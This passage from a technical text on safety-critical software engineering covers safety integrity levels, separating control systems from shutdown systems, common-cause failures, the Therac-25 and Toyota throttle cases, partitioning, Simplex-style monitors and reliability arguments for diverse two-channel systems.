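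At SIL 4, CASS expects a formal method, so the developers write the safety function in mathematical language and verify it by systematic analysis. They could then prove that no sequence of inputs leaves the vehicle driving when a person is less than 1.5 metres away. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings. If the description assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, the vehicle can slide into the person even though the proof is correct.

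Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, although the standard states that very high reliability is hard to show this way. The standard will probably continue to rely on prescribed methods, since the draft third edition of Part 3, which IEC circulated in 2025, keeps the guide to selecting them as a binding annex.

### Why the safety part stays small and stable

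*Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) describes the SIL as a way of deciding how much rigour a particular case warrants, because more rigour costs more money. Companies therefore have good reason to apply the strict methods to as little code as possible.

Suppose the vehicle has 200,000 lines of navigation code and 3,000 lines for the stop function, and each line takes five times as much work under the safety rules. Developers would do the work of 1,015,000 ordinary lines if they applied the rules to all the code, but only 215,000 if they applied them to the stop function alone. The saving depends on keeping the navigation code from disturbing the stop function. CASS requires developers to justify how they divide the software and to provide evidence that the parts do not interfere with each other.

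A small function is also easier to understand. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems and searching them specifically for dangerous failures. An analyst who looks for every departure from the intended behaviour has far more to check, so is more likely to miss something. Their 2011 article notes that the software of a nuclear protection system can in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, whereas air traffic control runs on huge networks of interacting programs. No single standard of proof could be equally practical for both. Where the complex part of a system cannot be simplified, engineers can sometimes add a small monitor and concentrate the proof on that.

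Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix may make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures would show that a fix had done no harm. This is a reason to leave proven safety software alone unless it has a fault or the hazard changes. The navigation team can still release a new planner every week, as long as the planner stays within the conditions that the stop function depends on, such as the maximum speed.

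### Whether a stricter process gives a lower failure rate

Each SIL comes with a failure rate and a set of development methods, but Redmill warns against assuming that using the methods achieves the rate. A SIL is a target, and for software nobody can normally prove that a product has reached it. He takes an example of a typical false argument from the safety engineers Hamilton and Rees. A customer requires a SIL 2 system, the developers follow the SIL 2 process, and they conclude that they have built a SIL 2 system. The developers can justifiably claim only that they followed the process, that it produced the appropriate evidence, and that an assessor confirmed this. Redmill thinks such evidence increases confidence but usually does not show that the system meets its target.

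*A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (Fenton and Neil) criticises many standards for requiring or recommending techniques that nobody has shown to be effective in practice. *Software Safety* (McDermid, 2001) questions whether risk varies with the level of rigour, and discusses relying on evidence about the finished product instead.

A method's past successes give only limited assurance that the next product will meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Even 11/12 is on the high side, because the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody has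 verified the earlier successes.

Aviation avoids the false inference by not assigning failure rates to software. DO-178C, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this policy in an earlier version of the standard, writing that the authorities demand a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". The policy more accurately reflects what engineers can know, but it leaves the safety calculation for the whole aircraft without a figure for software faults, which can be as deadly as a broken part.

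There is still a good case for the stricter methods. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called graded good practice a reasonable approach in principle. Careful specification and review can catch mistakes that tests would almost never trigger, and in the HSE's study of 34 incidents the specification was the most common primary cause. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest that evidence from a strict process is better interpreted as raising the probability that the software contains no relevant fault at all. A stop function of a few thousand lines might have none, in which case its software would never fail dangerously. This supports strict methods for small functions, but it does not produce a figure such as one failure in ten million hours.

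Data on how well the methods work is missing. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence, and no agreement among users of IEC 61508 on what they could claim after following a SIL process. Nobody was recording how often a property that developers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Companies could settle some of this without tests lasting thousands of years by comparing the dangerous faults that turn up in service in software built to SIL 1 and to SIL 3. A clear difference would support the methods, although Butler and Finelli caution that findings at moderate reliability may not hold at very high reliability.

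The disagreement over quantifying software reliability has continued. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that many software reliability models do not deserve confidence. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

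British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 dealt with the uncertainty by not letting a company assume that its safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully the company had developed it. A plant that needed stronger protection had to add a separate safety system, which gives the full benefit only if the two systems fail independently.

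## How safety functions are kept independent of the rest

A process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, normally has two sets of instruments. The basic process control system (BPCS) runs the plant, adjusting flows and temperatures to get the most product. The safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts the plant down if a measurement passes a limit, which may not happen for years. In the reactor example, the control system reads one thermometer and adjusts the cooling water, while the trip has its own thermometer, its own logic and its own valve in the feed line. A mistake in the controller's settings therefore cannot disable the trip.

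### Separate control and shutdown systems

IEC (2003), the first edition of the process industry standard IEC 61511, lets a company either build the control system to the rules for safety equipment or keep it separate enough that the shutdown system still works whatever the control system does. The two systems may exchange information, so an operator's screen can show the shutdown system's temperature reading. The shutdown system normally has to hold the plant in its safe state until someone resets the system. It also normally needs a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that closes the valves without going through the shutdown computer.

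Companies are often tempted to share a sensor or a valve between the two systems, because a second one costs money. Suppose the reactor had one feed valve, which the controller adjusted and the trip closed. If the valve jammed wide open, the extra feed would overheat the reactor, and the trip could not stop it. If this happened once in 50 years, the reactor would overheat this way 0.02 times a year, even if the rest of the trip worked perfectly. That is a hundred times the rate of explosions that the company can tolerate. The 2003 text forbids this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

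The control system can appear in a risk calculation as a cause of danger or as a protection against it, and the standards limit what a company may claim in each case. When it appears as a cause, IEC 61508-1, as Fowler points out, and IEC 61511 both prohibit claiming a rate lower than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour. A draft of IEC 61508-1, IEC (1997), explains that this figure is the upper edge of SIL 1, so a company that claimed a lower rate would be crediting ordinary equipment with the integrity of safety equipment.

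In an IEC answer reprinted in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*, even a company that claims a rate within the limit must demonstrate that rate, identify every reasonably foreseeable way the control system could fail dangerously, and keep the control system separate from all safety-related systems. According to the 1997 draft, the evidence for the rate can come from experience with the same system in a similar plant, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database.

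A company may count the control system as a protection that reduces a risk by a factor of up to about ten. The 2003 edition of the standard requires the factor to be below 10. The second edition, from 2016, allows exactly 10, according to a podcast by the process safety consultancy Kenexis, whose president, Ed Marszal, sits on the American committee for the standard. A company that claims a larger factor is claiming SIL 1 for the control system.

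### Counting the layers of protection

Process engineers often use layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed, to work out how reliable a shutdown function must be. They list the causes of a hazardous event, multiply the frequency of each cause by the probability that each protective layer fails, and add up the results.

Suppose the 0.1 overheatings a year in the earlier example have two causes. A fault in the control system closes the cooling valve 0.09 times a year, and the cooling pump stops 0.01 times a year. Besides the trip, the reactor has a control function that cuts back the feed when the temperature rises, and a mechanical relief valve that releases the pressure. Each of these fails on 1 demand in 10.

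| Cause of overheating | Times per year | Feed cutback fails | Relief valve fails | Events per year left for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system closes the cooling valve | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Cooling pump stops | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.1 | | | 0.0091 |

The company can tolerate 0.0002 explosions a year, so the trip may fail on at most 0.0002 / 0.0091 = 0.022 of demands, or about 1 in 45. This puts the trip in SIL 1. Without the relief valve, the limit would be 0.0022, which is SIL 2.

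The 1 in the first row means that the feed cutback gets no credit, because the system that would cut back the feed has just failed. Lundteigen gives this as a general rule. An analyst who entered 0.1 instead would calculate that the trip had to stop only 0.001 events a year, and would conclude that it could fail on 1 demand in 5. That requirement is too weak even for SIL 1, so the company might not treat the trip as a safety function at all. The real explosion rate would then be 0.0018 a year, nine times what the company can tolerate.

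The 2016 edition is a little less strict than Lundteigen's rule. Marszal explains it with a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, which can overheat and burst if the flow stops. The control system can turn the burner down to a minimum flame, which also avoids a long restart, and it can sound an alarm when the tubes get hot so that an operator steps in. If a pump failure stopped the flow, the company may count both measures, for a combined factor of 100. If the control system itself stopped the flow, the company may count only one. In practice that would have to be the alarm, since the burner function probably reads the same flow sensor as the failed control loop.

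Marszal says that more detailed calculations support this rule. Two functions with separate sensors, input and output cards and valves can together reduce the risk by a factor of 100 even if they share a processor, but a larger set that shares a processor can't reach a factor of 1,000. Adding a backup processor doesn't make functions in the same control system independent of each other, because the backup takes over only if the system notices that the main processor has failed, and the two processors share circuitry and firmware.

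### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two layers each fail on 1 demand in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. But suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1 in 900. The pair is eleven times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests, and more than nine tenths of its failures come from the shared cause.

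Adding a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps, because all three would still fail together on about 1 demand in 1,000. Keeping two layers but reducing the share of failures with a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the figure to about 1 in 5,000. Engineers therefore usually gain more from removing shared causes than from adding copies of the same equipment.

The 1997 draft lists the conditions protective systems must meet before engineers may treat them as independent. They must work in different ways and use different types of equipment. They must not share parts or services, such as a power supply, whose failure would disable them all. They must not share operating, maintenance or test procedures, and they must be far enough apart that no single foreseeable failure damages more than one of them. If a company cannot meet all these conditions, it must show by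 analysis that joint failures are rare enough for the risk reduction it needs.

Shared procedures can make separate devices fail together, which is easy to overlook. If a technician calibrates two thermometers with the same faulty instrument, both will read low, even if they have different manufacturers and sit at opposite ends of the reactor. The process can also be a shared cause. IEC 61511 mentions material that plugs both a relief valve and a shutdown sensor. Marszal adds the example of a single maintenance switch that bypasses several devices and that someone may forget to switch back.

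A shared cause between the control system and the trip is especially dangerous because it creates the demand and disables the protection at the same time. Suppose both systems use the same model of thermometer, and a software fault makes it read too low above 180 degrees. The controller receives a normal reading and lets the reactor overheat, and the trip does not act because it receives the same reading. According to the 2003 text, engineers may be unable to recognise such a problem in the first hazard analysis, since nobody has yet designed the protection. They may have to revisit the integrity requirements once they know what equipment the plant will use.

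These limits matter most where a plant relies heavily on instruments. According to Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers*, the 2016 edition singles out cases that need risk reduced by a factor of 10,000 or more, whether the company plans to use one shutdown system, several, or a mixture that includes the control system. The 2003 edition already advised companies to change the process or add other kinds of protection before relying on a single SIL 4 function.

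### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation in 1993.

The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a filter spread the rays out. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. The main hazard was that the machine would fire the strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong position, so that the beam reached the patient directly.

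The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. On the Therac-25, AECL left out much of that hardware and relied on software for the same checks. The program that ran the treatment and set up the beam also checked whether it was safe to fire.

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the software did not register a correction made within that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up for a mixture of the two. The patient was meant to receive 180 rads. Later simulations indicated a dose of between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The machine displayed only "Malfunction 54",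 and the operator, who was used to frequent minor faults, pressed the key to continue. A second patient at the same hospital received an overdose three weeks later.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error. Its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses, and nobody recognised it as a safety problem until after the Texas accidents. Years of safe use of the older machine were therefore evidence that its interlocks worked, but could easily be mistaken for evidence that its software was safe.

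The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different software cause. The program checked the turntable's position only when a certain variable was not zero. It added 1 to this variable on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

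AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, assuming that only a hardware failure could cause this. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machine and claimed that the change improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. The later accidents came from software faults that the modification did not address.

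Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a single bug, and also criticise AECL's engineering practices and handling of incident reports. Still, an independent interlock would have stopped the beam in the Texas and Yakima accidents even if no one had known about either bug. The corrective plan AECL eventually agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration included hardware that could shut off the beam and an independent measurement of the turntable's position.

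### Several programs on one computer

Separate computers add cost, weight and wiring, so makers of cars, aircraft and mobile robots often run safety functions and ordinary functions on the same computer. IEC 61508 then treats all the software on that computer as safety-related, unless the developers show that a failure in the ordinary software cannot harm the safety functions. If the safety functions have different safety integrity levels, the strictest level applies to all of them unless the developers show that they are independent. Fowler notes that independence is hard to show early in a project, before anyone has chosen the technology.

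In the warehouse vehicle, the rule would require developers to apply the methods meant for the 3,000 lines of the stop function to 200,000 lines of navigation code. To avoid this, they have to keep the navigation code and the stop function separate in memory, in time and in the data they exchange. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 has an annex on how to do this on a single computer, but the annex is not binding.

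Programs can interfere with each other through memory because a computer stores all its data in numbered cells. Suppose the route planner keeps a list with room for 100 waypoints and a bug makes it write a 101st. If the next cell holds the distance at which the stop function triggers, the bug might change that distance from 1.5 metres to 0.2 metres. A reviewer could read all 3,000 lines of the stop function without finding an error, because the error is in the planner.

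A memory protection unit prevents this by checking every memory access against a table of the cells each program may use. The circuit blocks any other access and alerts the operating system. The planner must not be able to change the table. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, so they need a similar filter of their own.

Interference in time happens when the planner keeps the processor busy while someone steps into the aisle. An operating system can prevent this by giving each program fixed slots. In every 10 milliseconds, the stop function might get 2 and the planner 7, with 1 in reserve. A hardware timer ends the planner's slot even if the planner is stuck in an endless loop. Giving the stop function a higher priority instead is less reliable, because it may still have to wait for something the planner has locked, such as a shared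 data file.

Developers often add a watchdog, a separate timer that applies the brake unless the stop function resets it on schedule. The reset has to come from the stop function itself, because if another program resets the timer, the watchdog may not apply the brake after the stop function has crashed.

Data exchange is harder to make safe because the programs are meant to affect each other. Suppose the planner sends the load's weight to the stop function, since a heavy load lengthens the stopping distance. The message could be lost, late, repeated or corrupted. The sender can add a counter and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the message's contents, and the receiver can reject any message with an unexpected counter value or a checksum that does not match the contents. If no valid message arrives within a set time, the stop function can default to the heaviest load.

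These checks do not help if the planner calculates the wrong weight and sends it correctly. The stop function could use its own weight sensor, or always assume the heaviest load. Assuming the heaviest load is simpler, but the vehicle will stop earlier than it needs to and make fewer deliveries.

Dividing a computer into protected parts in this way is called partitioning. A hypervisor is software that partitions a machine so that each part can run its own operating system. The navigation software could run on Linux, which has millions of lines of code, while the stop function runs on a much smaller operating system. If Linux crashes, the stop function keeps its memory and time slots.

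The hypervisor has to meet the strictest level of any function it separates, because a fault in it could affect them all. This reduces the work saved by separation but rarely cancels it out. In the earlier estimate for the vehicle, a hypervisor of 10,000 lines would raise the work from the equivalent of 215,000 ordinary lines to 265,000, still far below the 1,015,000 needed without separation.

Both people and programs can break the separation. Under IEC 61511, ordinary software counts as independent only if access to reprogram it cannot cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. A technician who logs in to change the layout of a production report should not be able to change the temperature at which the reactor trips.

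### Freedom from interference and split requirements in cars

In the car standard ISO 26262, "freedom from interference" means the absence of cascading failures, in which a fault in one element causes another to fail and violate a safety requirement. One example is music software overwriting the memory of the brake software. Developers consider memory and timing under both ISO 26262 and the annex to IEC 61508-3, and under ISO 26262 they also consider the exchange of information.

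The standard's definition of "independence" is stricter than freedom from interference. It requires that two elements be free from cascading failures and also have no shared cause that could make both fail. The music player and the brake software may lose power together without violating freedom from interference, because nobody relies on the music player to stop the car. But if the car depends on two brake computers to back each other up, a shared power supply means they are not independent, because losing it could disable both.

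Engineers need this stricter form when they split a safety requirement between two elements, which the standard calls ASIL decomposition. Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself. Engineers may then develop one or both to a lower level than the original. They can divide a requirement at ASIL D in three ways:

| Level of one element | Level of the other |
|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
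| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and D as 4, the levels in each pair add up to 4. This is only a memory aid, because the levels are not probabilities and nobody has shown that two ASIL B programs fail together as rarely as one ASIL D program fails alone. In the experiment with 27 versions of one program, different programmers made mistakes on the same inputs, which gives some reason to doubt it. The standard reduces the risk by keeping some requirements at the original level, including the targets for random hardware failures and the requirements for integrating the two elements.

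With a split into ASIL D and QM, one element still has to meet the full requirement, but the other needs no safety development. For example, an electric car must not accelerate strongly unless the driver asks it to. The large program that sets the motor's torque, balancing comfort, range and battery temperature, can be developed under ordinary quality management. A small ASIL D monitor compares the torque with the pedal position and cuts the power if they do not match. The split is valid only if the torque program cannot interfere with the monitor and no shared fault can cause both to fail.

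If the torque program and its monitor read the same pedal sensor, and that sensor wrongly reports a fully pressed pedal, the torque program will command full power and the monitor will not detect the error. The car therefore needs two pedal sensors, with separate power supplies and separate wiring to the programs.

### The dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle

In the 2000s Toyota used electronic throttles, in which a computer read the accelerator pedal and a motor opened the throttle, with no cable connecting pedal and throttle. Many drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick, but critics suspected the electronics too. US road safety officials asked NASA to investigate.

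NASA's engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry and analysed more than 280,000 lines of its software. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that explained the large throttle openings in the complaints. They did find that two particular faults in the pedal sensors, occurring together, could open the throttle without the computer detecting it, but they saw no sign that this was happening on the road. They also wrote that not finding proof did not mean the electronics could not cause such an event.

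The question of independence came before an Oklahoma jury in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry had left a highway and crashed in 2007, severely injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified about how the car checked its own throttle.

According to Barr, one software task, which the court called "Task X", calculated the throttle position and also ran many of the checks meant to catch a wrong position. If the task stopped, the throttle could stay open and those checks would stop too. A single flipped bit in the operating system's memory could stop the task, and the watchdog was not designed to detect that it had stopped. Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's memory detected and corrected flipped bits, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's did not.

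The car also had a second chip to monitor the main processor. Barr testified that its relevant check reacted only when the driver's use of the brake changed, so a driver who was already braking might have to release the brake pedal before the check worked. Philip Koopman, another expert for the plaintiffs, pointed out that the signals from both accelerator pedal sensors passed through one converter in the second chip. A fault in that converter could falsify both signals, although the second sensor was meant to expose errors in the first.

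Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash and argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Barr's team had shown on a test vehicle that the throttle could stay open after they deliberately stopped the task. The test did not show how often the task would stop in normal driving, or that it had stopped in Bookout's car. The jury found against Toyota, awarded $3 million in compensation and decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages, so no appeal court reviewed the findings.

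The NASA report and Barr's testimony conflict less than the headlines suggested. NASA looked for a fault that could explain the complaints and did not find one. Barr examined whether a fault in the throttle software could also disable the checks on that software, and concluded that it could. To claim freedom from interference, a developer must show that this cannot happen, so if Barr described the software correctly, the design would not have met the requirement, whatever caused the crash. ISO 26262 was published in November 2011, years after Toyota had designed the car, but engineers already knew from cases such as the Therac-25 that a program should not be the only check on itself.

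### Multicore chips and graphics processors

Time slots work well on a processor with one core, because only one program runs at a time. Modern chips have several cores that run programs at the same time but share the connection to memory and often share a cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Suppose the stop function has a core to itself and takes 1 millisecond when the other cores are idle. If the planner on another core reads large maps from memory, the stop function may have to wait for its own data and take 3 milliseconds, even though neither program has used the other's memory or time slots.

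Developers can reserve parts of the cache for each core and limit how much memory traffic each program may generate. But finding every shared resource is hard, because manufacturers do not always document how a chip's internal connections work. The delay caused by sharing also depends on what the other programs are doing at that moment, so a test can easily miss the worst case.

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States issued matching guidance on multicore chips in 2022 and 2024 respectively. They ask manufacturers to identify a chip's "interference channels", the shared resources through which one program can delay another, and to verify that they have dealt with each. If a manufacturer cannot show that the chip separates programs robustly, it has to measure the programs' longest running times with all the software running together. Partitioning then loses much of its economic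 benefit, because a new version of the planner could invalidate the timing evidence for an unchanged stop function.

Graphics processors make the timing even harder to predict. They perform thousands of calculations in parallel, which suits the neural networks that recognise people in camera images. Their built-in schedulers control when each task runs, but manufacturers publish little about how these schedulers work. On many vehicle chips, the graphics processor also shares memory with the ordinary cores, so a burst of image processing can slow down software that runs only on those cores.

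Some vehicle chips include a "safety island", a small group of cores with its own memory and clock, which can run a stop function while the rest of the chip processes images and plans routes. This provides much of the separation that two computers would. But the island shares a piece of silicon with the rest of the chip, so overheating or a manufacturing defect could affect both, and engineers have to include such shared causes of failure in their calculations. Hardware partitions also do not prevent interference inside a single trained neural network, where many functions depend on the same weights.

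## How a simple monitor lets a complex controller pursue performance

Even when partitioning stops the warehouse vehicle's navigation software from corrupting the stop function, that software can still drive the vehicle towards a person at full speed. To prevent this, engineers add a simple, assured function called a monitor, which checks the more capable controller and overrides it before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. Developers can then tune the controller for speed, even with methods that nobody knows how to prove safe, because the safety requirement falls on the monitor and on whatever takes over from the controller.

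### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers can prove safe, and switching logic that selects which one drives the machine. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of the simpler controller and the features of the high-performance one.

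*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later paper by Sha, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow but easy to prove correct, while a faster program may be too complicated to prove. The system gives the fast program a time limit and lets it move items, but not add, delete or change them. The system then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the result is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, no matter who wrote the fast program.

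Machines are harder to monitor, because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might take the machine out of the range in which the simple controller can still stabilise it, and to accept all other commands, even poor ones.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

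The unproven controller can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients can press a button on an infusion pump to give themselves more morphine. Nobody can verify in advance how a patient will use the button, so the pump has to remain safe however often the patient presses it.

According to Sha, engineers must still verify that faults in the complex software do not corrupt the simple controller or the switching logic, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite faults elsewhere. Memory protection and fixed time slots provide part of the evidence.

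### When the monitor has to take over

Let *S* be the set of states in which the machine is doing no harm. For the warehouse vehicle, these are the combinations of position and speed in which it is not touching anyone. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller, if it took over now, would keep the machine in *S* from then on. A vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second, half a metre from a person, is in *S* because it is not touching anyone, but it is outside *R* because its brake can no longer stop it in time.

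At each time step, the monitor calculates where the machine could be at the next step if it carried out the complex controller's command. If all the possible results are in *R*, the monitor accepts the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

This rule keeps the machine safe as long as it starts in *R*. An accepted command leaves the machine in *R*. If a command is rejected, the simple controller takes over while the machine is still in *R*, where by definition it can keep the machine safe. This holds whether the complex controller is a set of hand-written rules, a neural network or software full of bugs.

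For the vehicle, the simple controller is the brake. Suppose a new scanner reduces the delay before braking from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds, and the brake still slows the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance in metres at speed *v* is then

*d* = 0.2*v* + *v*²/3.

This gives 1.05 metres at 1.5 metres per second and 1.73 metres at 2 metres per second. Raising the speed by a third therefore requires about 65 percent more clear space, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

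The monitor must brake before the clear space falls to 1.05 metres, because the vehicle keeps moving and can speed up between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. Between two checks, a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second can travel 0.155 metres and reach 1.6 metres per second, from which it needs 1.17 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake if there is less than about 1.33 metres of clear space. With a threshold of 1.05 metres, it could let the vehicle accelerate with 1.1 metres left. At the next check, only 0.945 metres would remain, and the vehicle would hit the person.

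The calculation is valid only if the person stands still and the vehicle brakes as hard as assumed. Someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.9 metres in the 1.2 seconds it takes to stop, so the vehicle needs almost 3 metres, plus the allowance for the time between checks. If a wet floor halves the vehicle's deceleration, the stopping distance for a stationary person rises from 1.05 to 1.8 metres.

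Calculating the threshold from the current speed allows better performance than a fixed speed limit. In an empty aisle the planner can drive at 2 metres per second or more, as long as it slows to about 0.96 metres per second before it comes within half a metre of someone. The developers can let a learned planner decide how to slow down, because that is a performance question.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

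Simplex lets the complex controller operate without restriction up to the threshold and then takes over completely. On the vehicle, this means sudden full braking, which can throw the load off. A control barrier function instead makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe.

Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. They then require every command to satisfy

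d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that they choose. This limits how fast the machine may approach the edge. The smaller *h* is, the lower the limit, and at the edge itself *h* may not fall any further, so it never becomes negative.

To keep the algebra short, leave out the 0.2-second delay and let *g* be the clear distance to a stationary person. The vehicle is safe if *g* is at least the braking distance, so *h* = *g* − *v*²/3. If the vehicle accelerates at *u*, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed grows at rate *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − (2*v*/3)*u*. Putting this into the condition gives

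*u* ≤ 1.5α*h*/*v* − 1.5.

At 1.5 metres per second with α equal to 1 per second, this simplifies to *u* ≤ *h* − 1.5.

| Clear distance | *h* | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.25 | Acceleration of up to 0.75 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1.25 | Braking of at least 0.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.25 | Braking of at least 1.25 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | 0 | Full braking, 1.5 m/s² |

The filter selects the permitted acceleration closest to the one the controller requested. If the controller requests 0.5 metres per second squared at a distance of 3 metres, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 2 metres, it replaces the command with gentle braking. Some developers also use such filters while a controller is learning by trial and error.

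The filter gives a smoother ride, but it depends at every moment on an accurate model of how the machine responds. When several limits apply at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all. According to the ISO and IEC technical report on AI that the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes in India, the safe regions engineers calculate this way are also usually smaller than necessary. The report describes using the barrier function as a trigger for switching to a conventional controller, which makes the design similar to Simplex.

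### How much a monitor reduces the risk

Engineers cannot usually multiply the failure probabilities of two programs to get the probability that both fail, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where a similar multiplication is valid.

Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and engineers required it to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider the probability that the simple system contains a fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. They call a system without such a fault "perfect".

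Let *p*(A) be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and *p*(B) the probability that the simple system is imperfect. The two can fail together only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. Even then,

probability that both fail ≤ *p*(A) × *p*(B).

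The multiplication is valid because whether the simple system is perfect does not depend on the demand. A difficult demand makes the complex system more likely to fail, but it cannot introduce a fault into the simple one.

The result assumes that either system can bring the plant to a safe state by itself. It leaves out hardware failures, which engineers calculate separately. It also assumes that they know both probabilities. In practice they have to estimate them, and doubts about one system can spread to the other. If the complex system fails a test, for example, they may suspect that both development teams misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term *C* for causes common to both systems:

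probability that both fail ≤ *C* + *p*(A) × *p*(B).

In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *p*(A) is 1 in 1,000 and *p*(B) is 1 in 100, so the total is 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both systems to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000 because of the common causes.

A similar formula applies to a monitor that checks a continuously running controller. The rate of dangerous failures is at most the rate from shared causes plus the controller's own rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose the vehicle's navigation software would hit someone once in 10,000 hours without a monitor, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, and shared causes lead to a collision once in 10 million hours. The total is

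10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is within the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ from the hazard analysis.

With the monitor, the navigation software needs only 30,000 failure-free hours of testing to support its target of one failure in 10,000 hours, instead of the 12 million that the complete vehicle would need. 100 vehicles can complete this testing in 300 hours each. Engineers can leave the monitor on during the test and count the interventions that were necessary.

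The 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the monitor's design has a flaw, not a failure rate. Every vehicle in the fleet would share that flaw. For 1,000 vehicles that each work 4,000 hours a year, the average of 0.4 collisions a year from this cause therefore represents a 1 in 1,000 chance of up to 400 collisions a year. A company might reasonably consider this worse than the average suggests and introduce the vehicles gradually.

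The figure is also a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledged that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities. If the final tests reveal even one dangerous fault, developers can no longer claim that the simple system is perfect and have to replace it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a system that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*.

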